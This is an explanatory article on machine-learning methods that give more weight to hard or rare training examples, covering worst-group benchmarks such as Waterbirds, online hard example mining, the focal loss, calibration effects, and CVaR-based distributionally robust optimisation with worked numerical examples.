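# Upweighting hard and worst-group examples when training neural networks

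## Training loss, rare groups and wrong labels

Upweighting makes some training examples count more than others when a neural network learns. Ordinary training gives every example equal weight and minimises the average error. A network can therefore score well overall and still fail on cases that are rare in its training data, such as a seabird in a forest or a harmless comment that mentions a religious minority. Upweighting methods shift training towards hard examples, meaning those on which a model does badly. The methods differ mainly in how they find these examples. Some use the size of the current error, while others rely on groups that a person has defined in advance. Examples with wrong labels also look hard, which is a problem for all of these methods.

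### Cross-entropy and the average loss

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. In the training data every input comes with a label y, the answer that the network should give. The loss ℓ measures how badly the network does on one example. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that the network assigns to the labelled answer:

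ℓ = −log p

The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the label a probability p of 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 3.0 when p is 0.05. It approaches zero as p approaches 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The formula uses the label even when the label is wrong. If the network then puts 95% of its probability on the true answer, at most 5% remains for the label, and the loss is at least about 3.0.

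A network's behaviour depends on its parameters θ, often millions of numbers. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient, and the learning rate η scales the step. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every step would be slow, so training programs draw a mini-batch of perhaps 64 or 128 examples, average their gradients, take a step and draw the next batch.

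The quantity that ordinary training minimises is the average loss over all n training examples:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It is justified because the training average approximates the expected loss on new data, if the new data come from the same distribution. A kind of example that makes up 1% of the training set contributes 1% of the terms in the average, so the network can do badly on it without raising the average loss much.

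### Groups and spurious correlations

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. This is a spurious correlation, a link between an attribute (here, the background) and the label that holds for most training examples but not for the task itself.

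A group is a subset of the data that someone defines in advance. Here, each combination of label and background is a group, which makes four groups. The image counts for each group come from *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026). The accuracies beside them are for a network after ordinary training, and come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), a paper on upweighting the examples that a first model gets wrong.

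| Group | Training images | Test images | Test accuracy under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 96.3% |

A rule that looked only at the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but get every image in the two rare groups wrong. The trained network does better than this rule, but its errors are concentrated in the same two groups. Its worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 72.6%.

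The same network's average accuracy is 97.3%, but this is a weighted average. The test set shows each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups' test accuracies by the groups' shares of the *training* set, and later work has kept this convention. A plain average over the test images would be about 86%.

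Worst-group accuracy for ERM also varies widely between papers. Sagawa and colleagues found 60.0% after training to convergence with standard settings, and 63.7% when they tuned the settings for the worst group. Liu and colleagues also tuned for the worst group and got 72.6% with the same network architecture. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers therefore means little unless the baselines match. ERM still does poorly on the worst group in recent replications. Luo and colleagues (2026) report 73.2%. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the features of a small pretrained image network and found 56.5% on waterbirds on land, against 97.3% on landbirds on land.

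Papers on this subject often use three other datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to classify their hair as blond or not. Hair colour correlates with sex, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Liu and colleagues measured 95.6% average accuracy under ERM but 47.2% on blond men, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The crowd workers who produced the data often used words such as "never" and "nothing" in contradictions, so negation correlates with that label. The smallest of the six groups is entailment with a negation word, with 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, however, ERM reached 80.4% accuracy on this group and only 67.9% on neutral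 pairs with a negation word. Rare groups tend to be harder, but a group's size alone isn't enough to tell how hard it is.

The task in the WILDS benchmark version of CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. Toxicity correlates with mentions of eight demographic identities. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. ERM had an average accuracy of 92.6%, but its worst-group accuracy was 57.4%, on toxic comments that mention Christians. Accuracy was low on all eight toxic groups, between 57% and 75%. Liu and colleagues report that balancing the two labels in training worked about as well on this dataset as a method that uses group annotations. This suggests much of the low accuracy on toxic comments comes from the rarity of the toxic label, whichever identity a comment mentions.

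Researchers still use these benchmarks. *ProME* (2026), for example, tests its method on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The benchmarks all require someone to know the relevant attribute and annotate it, which for CivilComments means marking every identity in every comment. The expense of annotation is the main reason for methods that try to find the neglected examples from the loss alone.

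### Weighting and resampling

Suppose the groups are known and all four Waterbirds groups should count equally. Each should then make up a quarter of the training objective, but waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images. Weighting multiplies each image's loss by a weight, which is one quarter divided by its group's share of the images. This weight is about 21 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land. Resampling leaves the losses unchanged and draws from each group with probability one quarter.

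Weighting and resampling give the same gradient in expectation. Let aᵢ be the share that group i should have, fᵢ its share of the data, and gᵢ the gradient of its loss. Weighting draws group i with probability fᵢ and multiplies its gradient by aᵢ/fᵢ, so the group contributes fᵢ × (aᵢ/fᵢ) × gᵢ = aᵢgᵢ on average. Resampling draws the group with probability aᵢ and leaves its gradient unchanged, so the average contribution is also aᵢgᵢ.

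Resampling and weighting differ in the variance of their gradients, as An, Ying and Zhu (2020) show in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. The variance of a single draw is the mean of the squared gradient minus the square of the mean gradient. The squared mean is the same for both procedures, but group i contributes aᵢgᵢ² to the mean square under resampling and (aᵢ²/fᵢ)gᵢ² under weighting. The ratio of the second term to the first is the group's weight, aᵢ/fᵢ, so for waterbirds on land the term is about 21 times larger under weighting. Under weighting, a random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and roughly one batch in five contains none. The network then gets no gradient from that group until a later batch includes one of its images, whose gradient is multiplied by 21. Under resampling,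 about 32 of the 128 images in every batch come from the group.

High variance can send training to the wrong solution. An and colleagues construct a model with one parameter θ and two groups. The first group's loss has its minimum at θ = −1 and the second's at θ = 1, and each group's loss is flat on the other side of zero. The target proportions are 40% and 60%, which make θ = 1 the better solution, but the groups make up 90% and 10% of the data. Under weighting, a draw from the second group has a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, each such draw moves θ by three times its distance from 1, so θ lands on the other side of 1, twice as far away. Starting at 1.1, θ moves to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, which is in the valley of the worse solution. Under resampling, the same draw has a weight of 1 and halves the distance. For this example, the paper's stability conditions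 give a maximum learning rate of 2 with resampling and one third with weighting.

The example is artificial, and a lower learning rate removes this instability, although with a second artificial loss, weighting drifted to the worse minimum even at a rate of 0.12. Resampling also beat weighting on real data, but more modestly. An and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict which bank customers would take out a deposit, using data on 4,640 who did and 36,548 who did not. They measured the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary training scored 0.928, weighting 0.931 and resampling 0.952. They tested only one small network at default optimiser settings, so the result supports the direction the theory predicts more than the size of the effect.

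Many experiments upweight examples by sampling them more often. Sagawa and colleagues draw each group with equal probability for their weighted baseline, and Liu and colleagues repeat the chosen examples within each pass through the data. Neither procedure adds new images, so there are still only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and Luo and colleagues caution that repeating the same few examples encourages overfitting.

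### When the label is wrong

In the examples so far, the labels were right, and a high loss on a waterbird in a forest meant that the network needed more training on such birds. Real datasets also contain wrong labels, known as label noise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that three of the species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are landbirds. A bird of one of these species on a land background is an ordinary landbird in an ordinary setting, but its label places it among the waterbirds on land, the rarest group in the dataset. A network that correctly recognises it as a landbird therefore incurs a high loss.

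The errors are large enough to affect published results. Jo and colleagues trained a network with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, and measured 90.6% worst-group accuracy with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected ones. Correcting a label also moves the image to a different group, so the two accuracies were not measured on exactly the same images. Still, the 3.5-point gap is as large as many of the differences between competing methods.

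An invented dataset of 10,000 examples illustrates the problem. Of these, 9,700 are common cases with correct labels, and a partly trained network has a loss of 0.1 on each, which means it gives the labelled answer a probability of about 90%. Another 100 are rare cases with correct labels, each with a loss of 2.0 (a probability of about 14%). The remaining 200 are mislabelled, each with a loss of 3.0 (about 5%).

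| Kind of example | Number | Loss of each | Total loss | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correctly labelled | 9,700 | 0.1 | 970 | 55% |
| Rare, correctly labelled | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 11% |
| Mislabelled | 200 | 3.0 | 600 | 34% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.177 (average) | 1,770 | 100% |

Even under ERM, with no upweighting, the mislabelled examples make up 2% of the data but account for a third of the loss, three times the share of the rare cases. These shares somewhat overstate their influence on training, because the gradient grows more slowly than the loss. A mislabelled example here has 30 times the loss of a common one, but only about 10 times the gradient, measured at the network's output scores. Sorting this dataset by either loss or gradient would put all 200 wrong labels at the top and the rare cases just below them.

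The numbers are made up, and a dataset with cleaner labels or more rare cases would look better. The example also leaves out other causes of high loss. Early in training, the network has not yet learned even the common cases. Some inputs are ambiguous. If informed people would split evenly between two labels, the best possible prediction is 50% for each, and the loss stays at 0.69 however long training continues. The loss alone is not enough to tell whether an example is rare, not yet learned, ambiguous or mislabelled, so a training rule that favours high loss may favour any of these.

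## Hardness as current loss in object detection

In the simplest definition, a hard example is one on which the current model has a high loss, so the ranking of examples by hardness changes as the model learns. Much of the early work with this definition concerned object detection, the task of finding every object of certain classes in an image and drawing a box around each. Detectors usually turn this task into classification by assigning each of many candidate regions of the image either an object class or the label "background".

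Almost all of the regions are background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports up to 100,000 background examples per object for detectors that slide a window across the whole image, and about 70 per object for detectors that first pick out promising regions. Most background regions are also easy. One patch of sky looks much like another, and a partly trained detector already classifies nearly all background regions correctly.

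### Bootstrapping with false alarms

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, built a face detector that classified windows of 19 by 19 pixels at every position and at several scales. They had few pictures of faces, so they used all they could find. For non-faces they had the opposite problem. Any window without a face is a valid example, and even a few photographs contain more of these than they could store or train on. They therefore chose the non-faces with a procedure that they called a "boot-strap" strategy:

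1. Start with the face examples and a small set of non-faces.
2. Train the classifier on the current set.
3. Run the detector on random images and collect the windows that it wrongly classifies as faces.
4. Add these false alarms to the non-faces and return to step 2.

The final training set had 47,316 windows, of which 4,150 were faces. The detector found 96.3% of the faces in 301 good-quality portraits, with three false alarms, and 79.9% of the 149 faces in a set of more cluttered pictures, with five false alarms. Sung and Poggio varied the classifier, the distance measure and the model of non-faces in further experiments, but they did not compare bootstrapping with a random choice of non-faces, so their results don't show how much training on false alarms contributed. In *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade applied the same idea to a neural network and added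 false detections to the training set while the network was still training.

The procedure later became known as hard negative mining and was a standard way to train support vector machines (SVMs) for detection. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary and a margin on either side of it. An example on the correct side and beyond the margin has a loss of exactly zero. The training program keeps a working set of examples and trains the SVM on it to convergence. It then drops the examples beyond the margin on the correct side, adds new ones that violate the margin, and trains again. Shrivastava and colleagues cite a proof that this reaches the same solution as training on the full dataset. The result makes sense because the dropped examples had no loss. Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, and the guarantee does not carry over to a neural network trained on a selection of its hardest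 examples.

Hard negative mining is also difficult to use with neural networks because it alternates between searching for examples with a fixed model and training the model on a fixed set of examples. A deep detector needs hundreds of thousands of small training steps, and pausing them to search through hundreds of images would slow training badly. One solution is to alternate only once. In *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2016) trained a deep face detector as usual, collected its false alarms on the training images, and trained it again with those false alarms in every mini-batch. The second detector did clearly better on a benchmark of 5,171 faces, but it required a second round of training.

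### Online hard example mining

Shrivastava and colleagues avoided the pause by searching within each mini-batch. They used Fast R-CNN, a detector with two parts. A convolutional network processes the whole image once to produce a map of visual features. A smaller network then uses the part of the map under each candidate region to predict the region's class and correct the position of its box. A separate algorithm supplies about 2,000 candidate regions per image.

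A region's label depends on how much it overlaps the boxes that human annotators drew. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A region counts as an object if its IoU with an annotated box is at least 0.5. Standard Fast R-CNN training draws 128 regions at random from two images, a quarter of them objects. It takes background regions only from those with an IoU of at least 0.1, on the assumption that regions that touch an object are the most confusing.

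Online hard example mining (OHEM) replaces these rules with the loss itself. Each training step works as follows:

1. The convolutional network processes two images, and the smaller network computes the loss of all their candidate regions, about 4,000 in total. This is a forward pass only, with no gradients.
2. The program sorts each image's regions by loss.
3. It keeps the region with the highest loss and removes every lower-loss region whose IoU with it exceeds 0.7. It then moves on to the highest-loss region that remains and repeats the step. Without this removal, one mistake could fill the batch with near-copies of the same region.
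4. The 64 hardest remaining regions from each image, 128 in all, go through a second forward pass and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and updates both networks.

The first pass over all regions takes fairly little compute because the regions share one feature map. OHEM also doesn't need a fixed ratio of objects to background. If a class is undersampled, the loss on that class rises until its regions enter the batch.

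Detection benchmarks measure accuracy by average precision (AP). *Recent Advances in Object Detection in the Age of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Ogier du Terrail and Jurie, 2019) defines precision as the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall as the share of the real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AP averages the precision over a range of recall levels. The PASCAL VOC benchmark accepts a box if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. COCO, a larger and harder benchmark, averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so scores on it are lower.

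Shrivastava and colleagues compared several ways of choosing regions on PASCAL VOC 2007, with a smaller network (VGGM) and a larger one (VGG16). The figures are average precision (AP) in per cent, averaged over the 20 object classes.

| Choice of regions | VGGM | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 at random, background IoU at least 0.1 | 59.6 | 67.2 |
| 128 at random, any background | 57.2 | 67.5 |
| 2,048 per batch, any background | 60.4 | 68.7 |
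| OHEM, hardest 128 | 62.0 | 69.9 |

The third row matters most for judging the method because it shows how much of OHEM's gain a large batch can produce alone. Easy regions have small gradients, so a large batch might focus on hard regions without any selection. With a retuned learning rate, the large batch produced a third of OHEM's gain over the standard method on VGGM and more than half of it on VGG16. Selecting regions by loss added another 1.6 and 1.2 points, respectively. OHEM was also less sensitive to the number of images per batch. Using one image instead of two lowered the standard method's score on VGG16 by about a point and OHEM's by only 0.2.

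OHEM also raised AP from 65.7% to 69.8% on PASCAL VOC 2012 and from 19.7% to 22.6% on COCO, although the COCO baseline came from a public leaderboard and not from a matched training run. The improvement was uneven across classes. On VOC 2007, AP rose from 37.8% to 46.5% for bottles and from 42.2% to 47.9% for chairs, but fell from 74.6% to 71.2% for aeroplanes and from 68.7% to 66.2% for sofas. Shrivastava and colleagues could not explain why some classes benefited more. The comparisons also used equal numbers of training steps, but not equal training time. With VGG16, a step took 1.00 seconds under OHEM and 0.57 seconds under the standard method.

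### The focal loss

In a two-stage detector such as Fast R-CNN, a first stage cuts the candidate boxes down to a few thousand before the network classifies them. One-stage detectors skip this step and classify a dense grid of about 100,000 boxes across the image. In 2017 they were faster than two-stage detectors but less accurate. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) blamed the extreme imbalance between objects and background for the lower accuracy, and changed the loss function so that training could use every box.

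Let p_t be the probability that the detector assigns to the labelled answer, whether that answer is an object or background. Cross-entropy is −log p_t. The focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as p_t grows:

FL(p_t) = −(1 − p_t)^γ log p_t

The parameter γ sets how strongly the loss discounts easy examples. At γ = 0 the factor is always 1, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 2, the setting that worked best for Lin and colleagues, an example with p_t = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with p_t = 0.1 keeps 81%.

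Suppose an image has 99,900 easy background boxes at p_t = 0.99 and 100 hard examples at p_t = 0.1. The cross-entropy is 0.01 for each easy box and 2.3 for each hard one, but there are 999 times as many easy boxes. The table gives the totals for each group. The last two rows give the summed sizes of the gradients at the detector's output score.

| Quantity | Easy boxes | Hard examples | Easy share |
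|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1,004 | 230 | 81% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.10 | 187 | 0.05% |
| Gradient of cross-entropy | 999 | 90 | 92% |
| Gradient of focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.3% |

Class weights alone could not produce this shift, because they depend only on the label. An easy patch of sky and a background patch that looks like an object would get the same weight.

The gradient rows follow from a short derivation. Let x be the score for the labelled answer before the sigmoid function converts it into the probability p_t. The slope of the sigmoid is dp_t/dx = p_t(1 − p_t). The product rule gives the derivative of the focal loss with respect to p_t:

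dFL/dp_t = γ(1 − p_t)^(γ−1) log p_t − (1 − p_t)^γ / p_t

Multiplying by p_t(1 − p_t) gives the gradient at the score:

dFL/dx = (1 − p_t)^γ (γ p_t log p_t + p_t − 1)

For cross-entropy the same gradient is p_t − 1. The ratio of the two is a function that Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) analyse in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*:

g(p_t, γ) = (1 − p_t)^γ − γ p_t (1 − p_t)^(γ−1) log p_t

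The first term is the factor in the loss itself. The second term arises because raising p_t also shrinks that factor, and it is never negative, since log p_t is at most zero. Relative to cross-entropy, the gradient is therefore reduced less than the loss. At γ = 2 and p_t = 0.9, the loss is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy, but the gradient is only about 35 times smaller. For hard examples, the focal loss can have a larger gradient than cross-entropy, even though the loss itself is never larger. At γ = 2, the ratio of the two gradients is about 1.22 at p_t = 0.1 and drops below 1 once p_t passes about 0.3.

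### Results on COCO

Lin and colleagues tested the loss with RetinaNet, a one-stage detector they designed for the purpose. Their first training run with plain cross-entropy diverged. An untrained detector assigns an object probability of about 0.5 to every box, so 100,000 boxes start with a combined loss of about 69,000, nearly all of it from background. They fixed this by setting the output layer so that every box starts with an object probability of 0.01, which cuts the initial background loss to about 1,000. With this change alone, cross-entropy reached 30.2 AP on COCO.

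The next step was to weight objects by α and background by 1 − α. The best choice, α = 0.75, gave 31.1 AP. Replacing cross-entropy with the focal loss at γ = 2 raised this to 34.0 AP on the same network. Most of the gain came at low values of γ, with 32.9 AP at γ = 0.5 and 33.7 at γ = 1. At γ = 5, AP fell to 32.2. The best α at γ = 2 was 0.25, which gives an object box a smaller weight than a background box, because objects no longer need extra weight once the loss discounts the easy background.

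The loss's exact formula mattered little. Lin and colleagues tried a different function that also gives well-classified examples a small loss, and it reached 33.8 and 33.9 AP at two settings. They expected any loss with similar properties to work equally well.

They also compared the focal loss with OHEM on a larger network, where the focal loss reached 36.0 AP and the best version of OHEM reached 32.8. OHEM may do worse partly because it discards easy examples altogether. A batch of 128 boxes out of 100,000 leaves out more than 99.8% of them. But larger batches lowered OHEM's AP, to 31.0 for 256 boxes and 27.6 for 512 at the same overlap threshold, so the number of discarded boxes cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison also covers only one-stage detectors, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues designed OHEM for a detector whose first stage had already removed most of the background.

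### Why the loss was a good guide

Both methods depend on a mass of easy examples that training can neglect with little harm to the detector. Shrivastava and colleagues measured this indirectly by computing the average loss over *all* regions of the training images, easy and hard, for detectors trained in different ways. The detector trained with OHEM had the lowest average, although it never trained on most of those regions. Ordinary training is meant to minimise this average, but concentrating on the hardest regions lowered it further in the same number of steps. The easy regions were so redundant that the detector learned them anyway.

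An analysis of a trained RetinaNet by Lin and colleagues also suggests that γ mainly affects the loss from background boxes. They calculated how the loss was distributed over about 10 million background boxes and 100,000 object boxes. The hardest 20% of object boxes accounted for roughly half of the object loss, and raising γ changed this share only slightly. But raising γ to 2 concentrated the vast majority of the background loss on a small fraction of the background boxes.

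The focal loss should help less when a detector already handles its easy background well. Yun, Tai and colleagues tested this in *Focal Loss in 3D Object Detection* (2018), using two detectors, 3D-FCN and VoxelNet, to find cars in laser scans from the KITTI driving dataset. Each scan gave 50,000 to 70,000 candidate boxes, fewer than 30 of which contained an object. For the moderately difficult cars, the best 3D-FCN model improved from 33.1 to 35.9 AP, but the best VoxelNet model improved only from 58.1 to 58.4. Changing γ hardly altered the distribution of VoxelNet's background loss, and Yun and colleagues concluded that ordinary cross-entropy already handled the hard background well in that detector.

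Their largest reported gain, 11.2 points, is less reliable than this comparison because it comes from models at the end of training, where scores varied erratically with γ. VoxelNet's bird's-eye-view score for moderately difficult cars rose from 61.4 at γ = 0 to 69.7 at γ = 0.1, then fell to 60.4 at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0.1 the focal loss is still close to cross-entropy, since a box at p_t = 0.99 keeps 63% of its loss. The eight-point jump is therefore more likely to come from chance differences between training runs than from the loss function.

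Detection labels also suit these methods better than the labels in most other tasks. RetinaNet labels a box as an object if its IoU with an annotated box is at least 0.5 and as background if the IoU is below 0.4, and training ignores the boxes in between. This removes many borderline cases whose loss would stay high however long training continued. A high loss on one of the remaining boxes is more likely to come from a real mistake, such as mistaking a poster for a person.

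Lin and colleagues note that the focal loss does the "opposite" of a robust loss. Robust losses, such as the Huber loss, reduce the influence of examples with large errors, on the assumption that many are outliers. The focal loss instead reduces the influence of examples with small errors. It leaves the influence of outliers almost unchanged, including that of real objects that the annotators missed and that are therefore labeled as background.

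### Effects on confidence

Changing the loss also changes a network's output probabilities. A calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Modern networks trained with cross-entropy tend to be overconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues trace this to the later part of training, when a network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly. Training can still lower the cross-entropy by enlarging the weights, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1 and makes the network increasingly confident in its wrong answers on test images.

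Under the focal loss, the gradient weakens once p_t is moderately high, which reduces the pressure to enlarge the weights. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, a standard 50-layer network had a calibration error of 17.5% with cross-entropy and 5.1% with the focal loss at γ = 3. Its classification error hardly changed, going from 23.3% to 22.8%.

Temperature scaling, a simpler remedy, removes most of this advantage. It divides all the scores of a trained network by one number, the temperature, chosen on separate validation data. It lowered the calibration errors of the same two networks to 3.4% and 2.0%, reducing the focal loss's lead from 12 points to 1.5.

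The focal loss can also overcorrect. With cross-entropy, the best possible prediction for an ambiguous input is the true probability of each label. A loss with this property is called proper, and Mukhoti and colleagues note that the focal loss is in general not proper. Suppose that 90% of the examples that look like a given input have label A and 10% have label B. If the model assigns a probability p to A, its expected focal loss at γ = 2 is:

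−0.9(1 − p)² log p − 0.1p² log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p ≈ 0.69, not at 0.9. The model still gives the right label the higher probability, but even a perfectly trained model would be underconfident. If every label is certain, this problem disappears, because the loss is then lowest at p = 1.

This bias improves calibration when it offsets overconfidence, but worsens it when the network has little overconfidence. On a dataset of film reviews labeled by sentiment, Mukhoti and colleagues measured a calibration error of 7.4% with cross-entropy and 16.1% with the focal loss at γ = 3. The best temperature for the focal-loss network was 0.5. A temperature below 1 makes predictions more confident, so the network had been underconfident. After temperature scaling, the error was 1.8% with the focal loss and 2.6% with cross-entropy.

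Yun and colleagues found that higher values of γ in the focal loss reduced the probabilities that both of their detectors assigned to real cars, so they had to lower the confidence threshold in the final filtering step to keep the correct boxes. A threshold chosen for a detector trained with cross-entropy can therefore discard correct detections after a switch to the focal loss, even if the new detector ranks the boxes better.

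## Minimising the loss of the worst-off fraction of examples

Online hard example mining is a rule for choosing examples. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from an objective and derives the choice from it. Instead of assuming that future data will follow the training distribution P, it allows for any distribution Q in a set U around P, and looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss under the worst of these distributions:

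min over θ of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(x, y; θ)] ]

The formula describes a game in which an imaginary adversary shifts weight towards the examples on which the current model has the highest loss, and the learner then lowers the reweighted loss. The set U limits which reweightings the adversary can choose. If U contains only P, the objective is ERM. If it contains every possible reweighting of the training examples, the adversary puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss.

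### Conditional value at risk

The simplest limit in between is a cap on the weight of each example. For n training examples with losses ℓᵢ, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is

CVaR_α = max Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ, where wᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≤ 1/(αn)

The adversary does best by giving the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the weight runs out. CVaR is therefore the average loss over the worst-off fraction α of the examples. Take five examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 2.4, and let α be 0.4. The maximum weight is 1/(0.4 × 5) = 0.5, so the two examples with the highest losses get half the weight each, and the CVaR is (1.0 + 2.4)/2 = 1.7, compared with a mean loss of 0.8 over all five.

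Rockafellar and Uryasev derived an equivalent formula that uses a threshold η in place of the weights:

CVaR_α = min over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) ]

At η = 1.0 only the last loss exceeds the threshold, by 1.4. The average excess over all five examples is 0.28, so the result is again 1.0 + 0.28/0.4 = 1.7. Any threshold between 0.3 and 1.0 gives the same result, while η = 0 gives 2.0 and η = 2 gives 2.2.

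The threshold form suits neural networks because, for a fixed η, it is an ordinary average that one can estimate from mini-batches. A common shortcut is to train on the highest-loss fraction of each batch, much as online hard example mining does. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this shortcut to train several networks at different values of α, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

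The shortcut underestimates the CVaR of the full dataset. With only one example per batch, the worst 40% of the batch is that example, so the average over batches is the plain mean of 0.8. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) derived bounds on this bias for convex losses. The paper's mini-batch algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that process the whole dataset at every step.

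### A guarantee for unnamed groups

CVaR at level α is an upper bound on the average loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Suppose a subgroup's share is β ≥ α. Its average loss gives each member a weight of 1/(βn) and every other example a weight of zero. Since 1/(βn) is at most 1/(αn), the cap allows this weighting, so the subgroup's average loss cannot exceed the maximum. The bound holds even when subgroup membership is unknown, and it covers overlapping subgroups.

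A low enough CVaR also limits the error rate. With two classes, a misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. If the CVaR is 0.1, no subgroup of the required size can have an error rate above 0.1/0.69, or about 14%. This limit applies only to the data used to compute the CVaR, and a network can still do worse on new examples.

To cover the rarest group in Waterbirds, α has to be about 1.2%, so the objective depends on only 56 images at a time. Wang and colleagues keep α at 50% or above because training on a much smaller part of each batch, such as 38 of 128 examples, can cause large, unstable updates.

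### Groups that shrink

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applies DRO to services that retrain on their users' data. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The next model is then trained on fewer examples of that accent and may work even worse for the remaining speakers. In the paper's model of this process, a group with N users and average loss R has N × ν(R) + b users in the next round, where ν(R) is the fraction who stay and b is the number who join.

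Even groups that start out equal in size can become unequal. Suppose a service must choose one number θ for two groups whose ideal values are −1 and 1, and each group's loss is the squared distance from θ to its ideal value. With equal groups, ERM chooses θ = 0 and both have a loss of 1. If the second group grows to 55% of the population by chance, ERM moves θ to 0.1, and the losses become 1.21 and 0.81. If the retention rate is e^(−R), where R is a group's loss, 30% of the first group and 44% of the second stay. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balanced state is unstable in this case, so small differences grow.

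Their remedy replaces the cap on individual weights with a limit on the chi-squared divergence, the average squared deviation of the relative weights from 1. The resulting objective uses a threshold η, as CVaR does, but squares each loss's excess over η, so the highest losses count for more. With a suitable limit, this objective also bounds the loss of every group above a chosen size. In a simulated classification task, the minority group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds of ERM in most runs, but stayed at about 80% under DRO.

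Hashimoto and colleagues also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype tweets with one of the systems and report whether they would keep using it, then used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. When African-American English was the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slight falls for the other dialect. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were assigned, and the researchers did not observe actual users leaving over time. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans or admissions, because the examples it protects may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination.

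### The cost of a better tail

In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) measured how much such objectives improve performance on hard cases and reduce it on average. They replaced between 0% and 10% of the handwritten digits in a training set with typed ones, without giving the classifier any information about which digits were typed. The classifier was a linear layer on top of a small network's features, and the robust version used a chi-squared limit.

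| Typed digits in training | Error on typed digits, ERM | Error on typed digits, DRO | Error on typed nines, ERM | Error on typed nines, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The error on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 points. With no typed digits in training, DRO helped little overall, and the error on typed sixes rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. This fits the theory, since the adversary can only reweight examples in the training set.

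In a second experiment, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, the correct breed was among the top five guesses for 17% of the images of the hardest breed under DRO, compared with 3% under ERM. This result is harder to interpret because overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, which a trade between average and tail performance cannot explain. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO also acted as regularisation, reducing overfitting.

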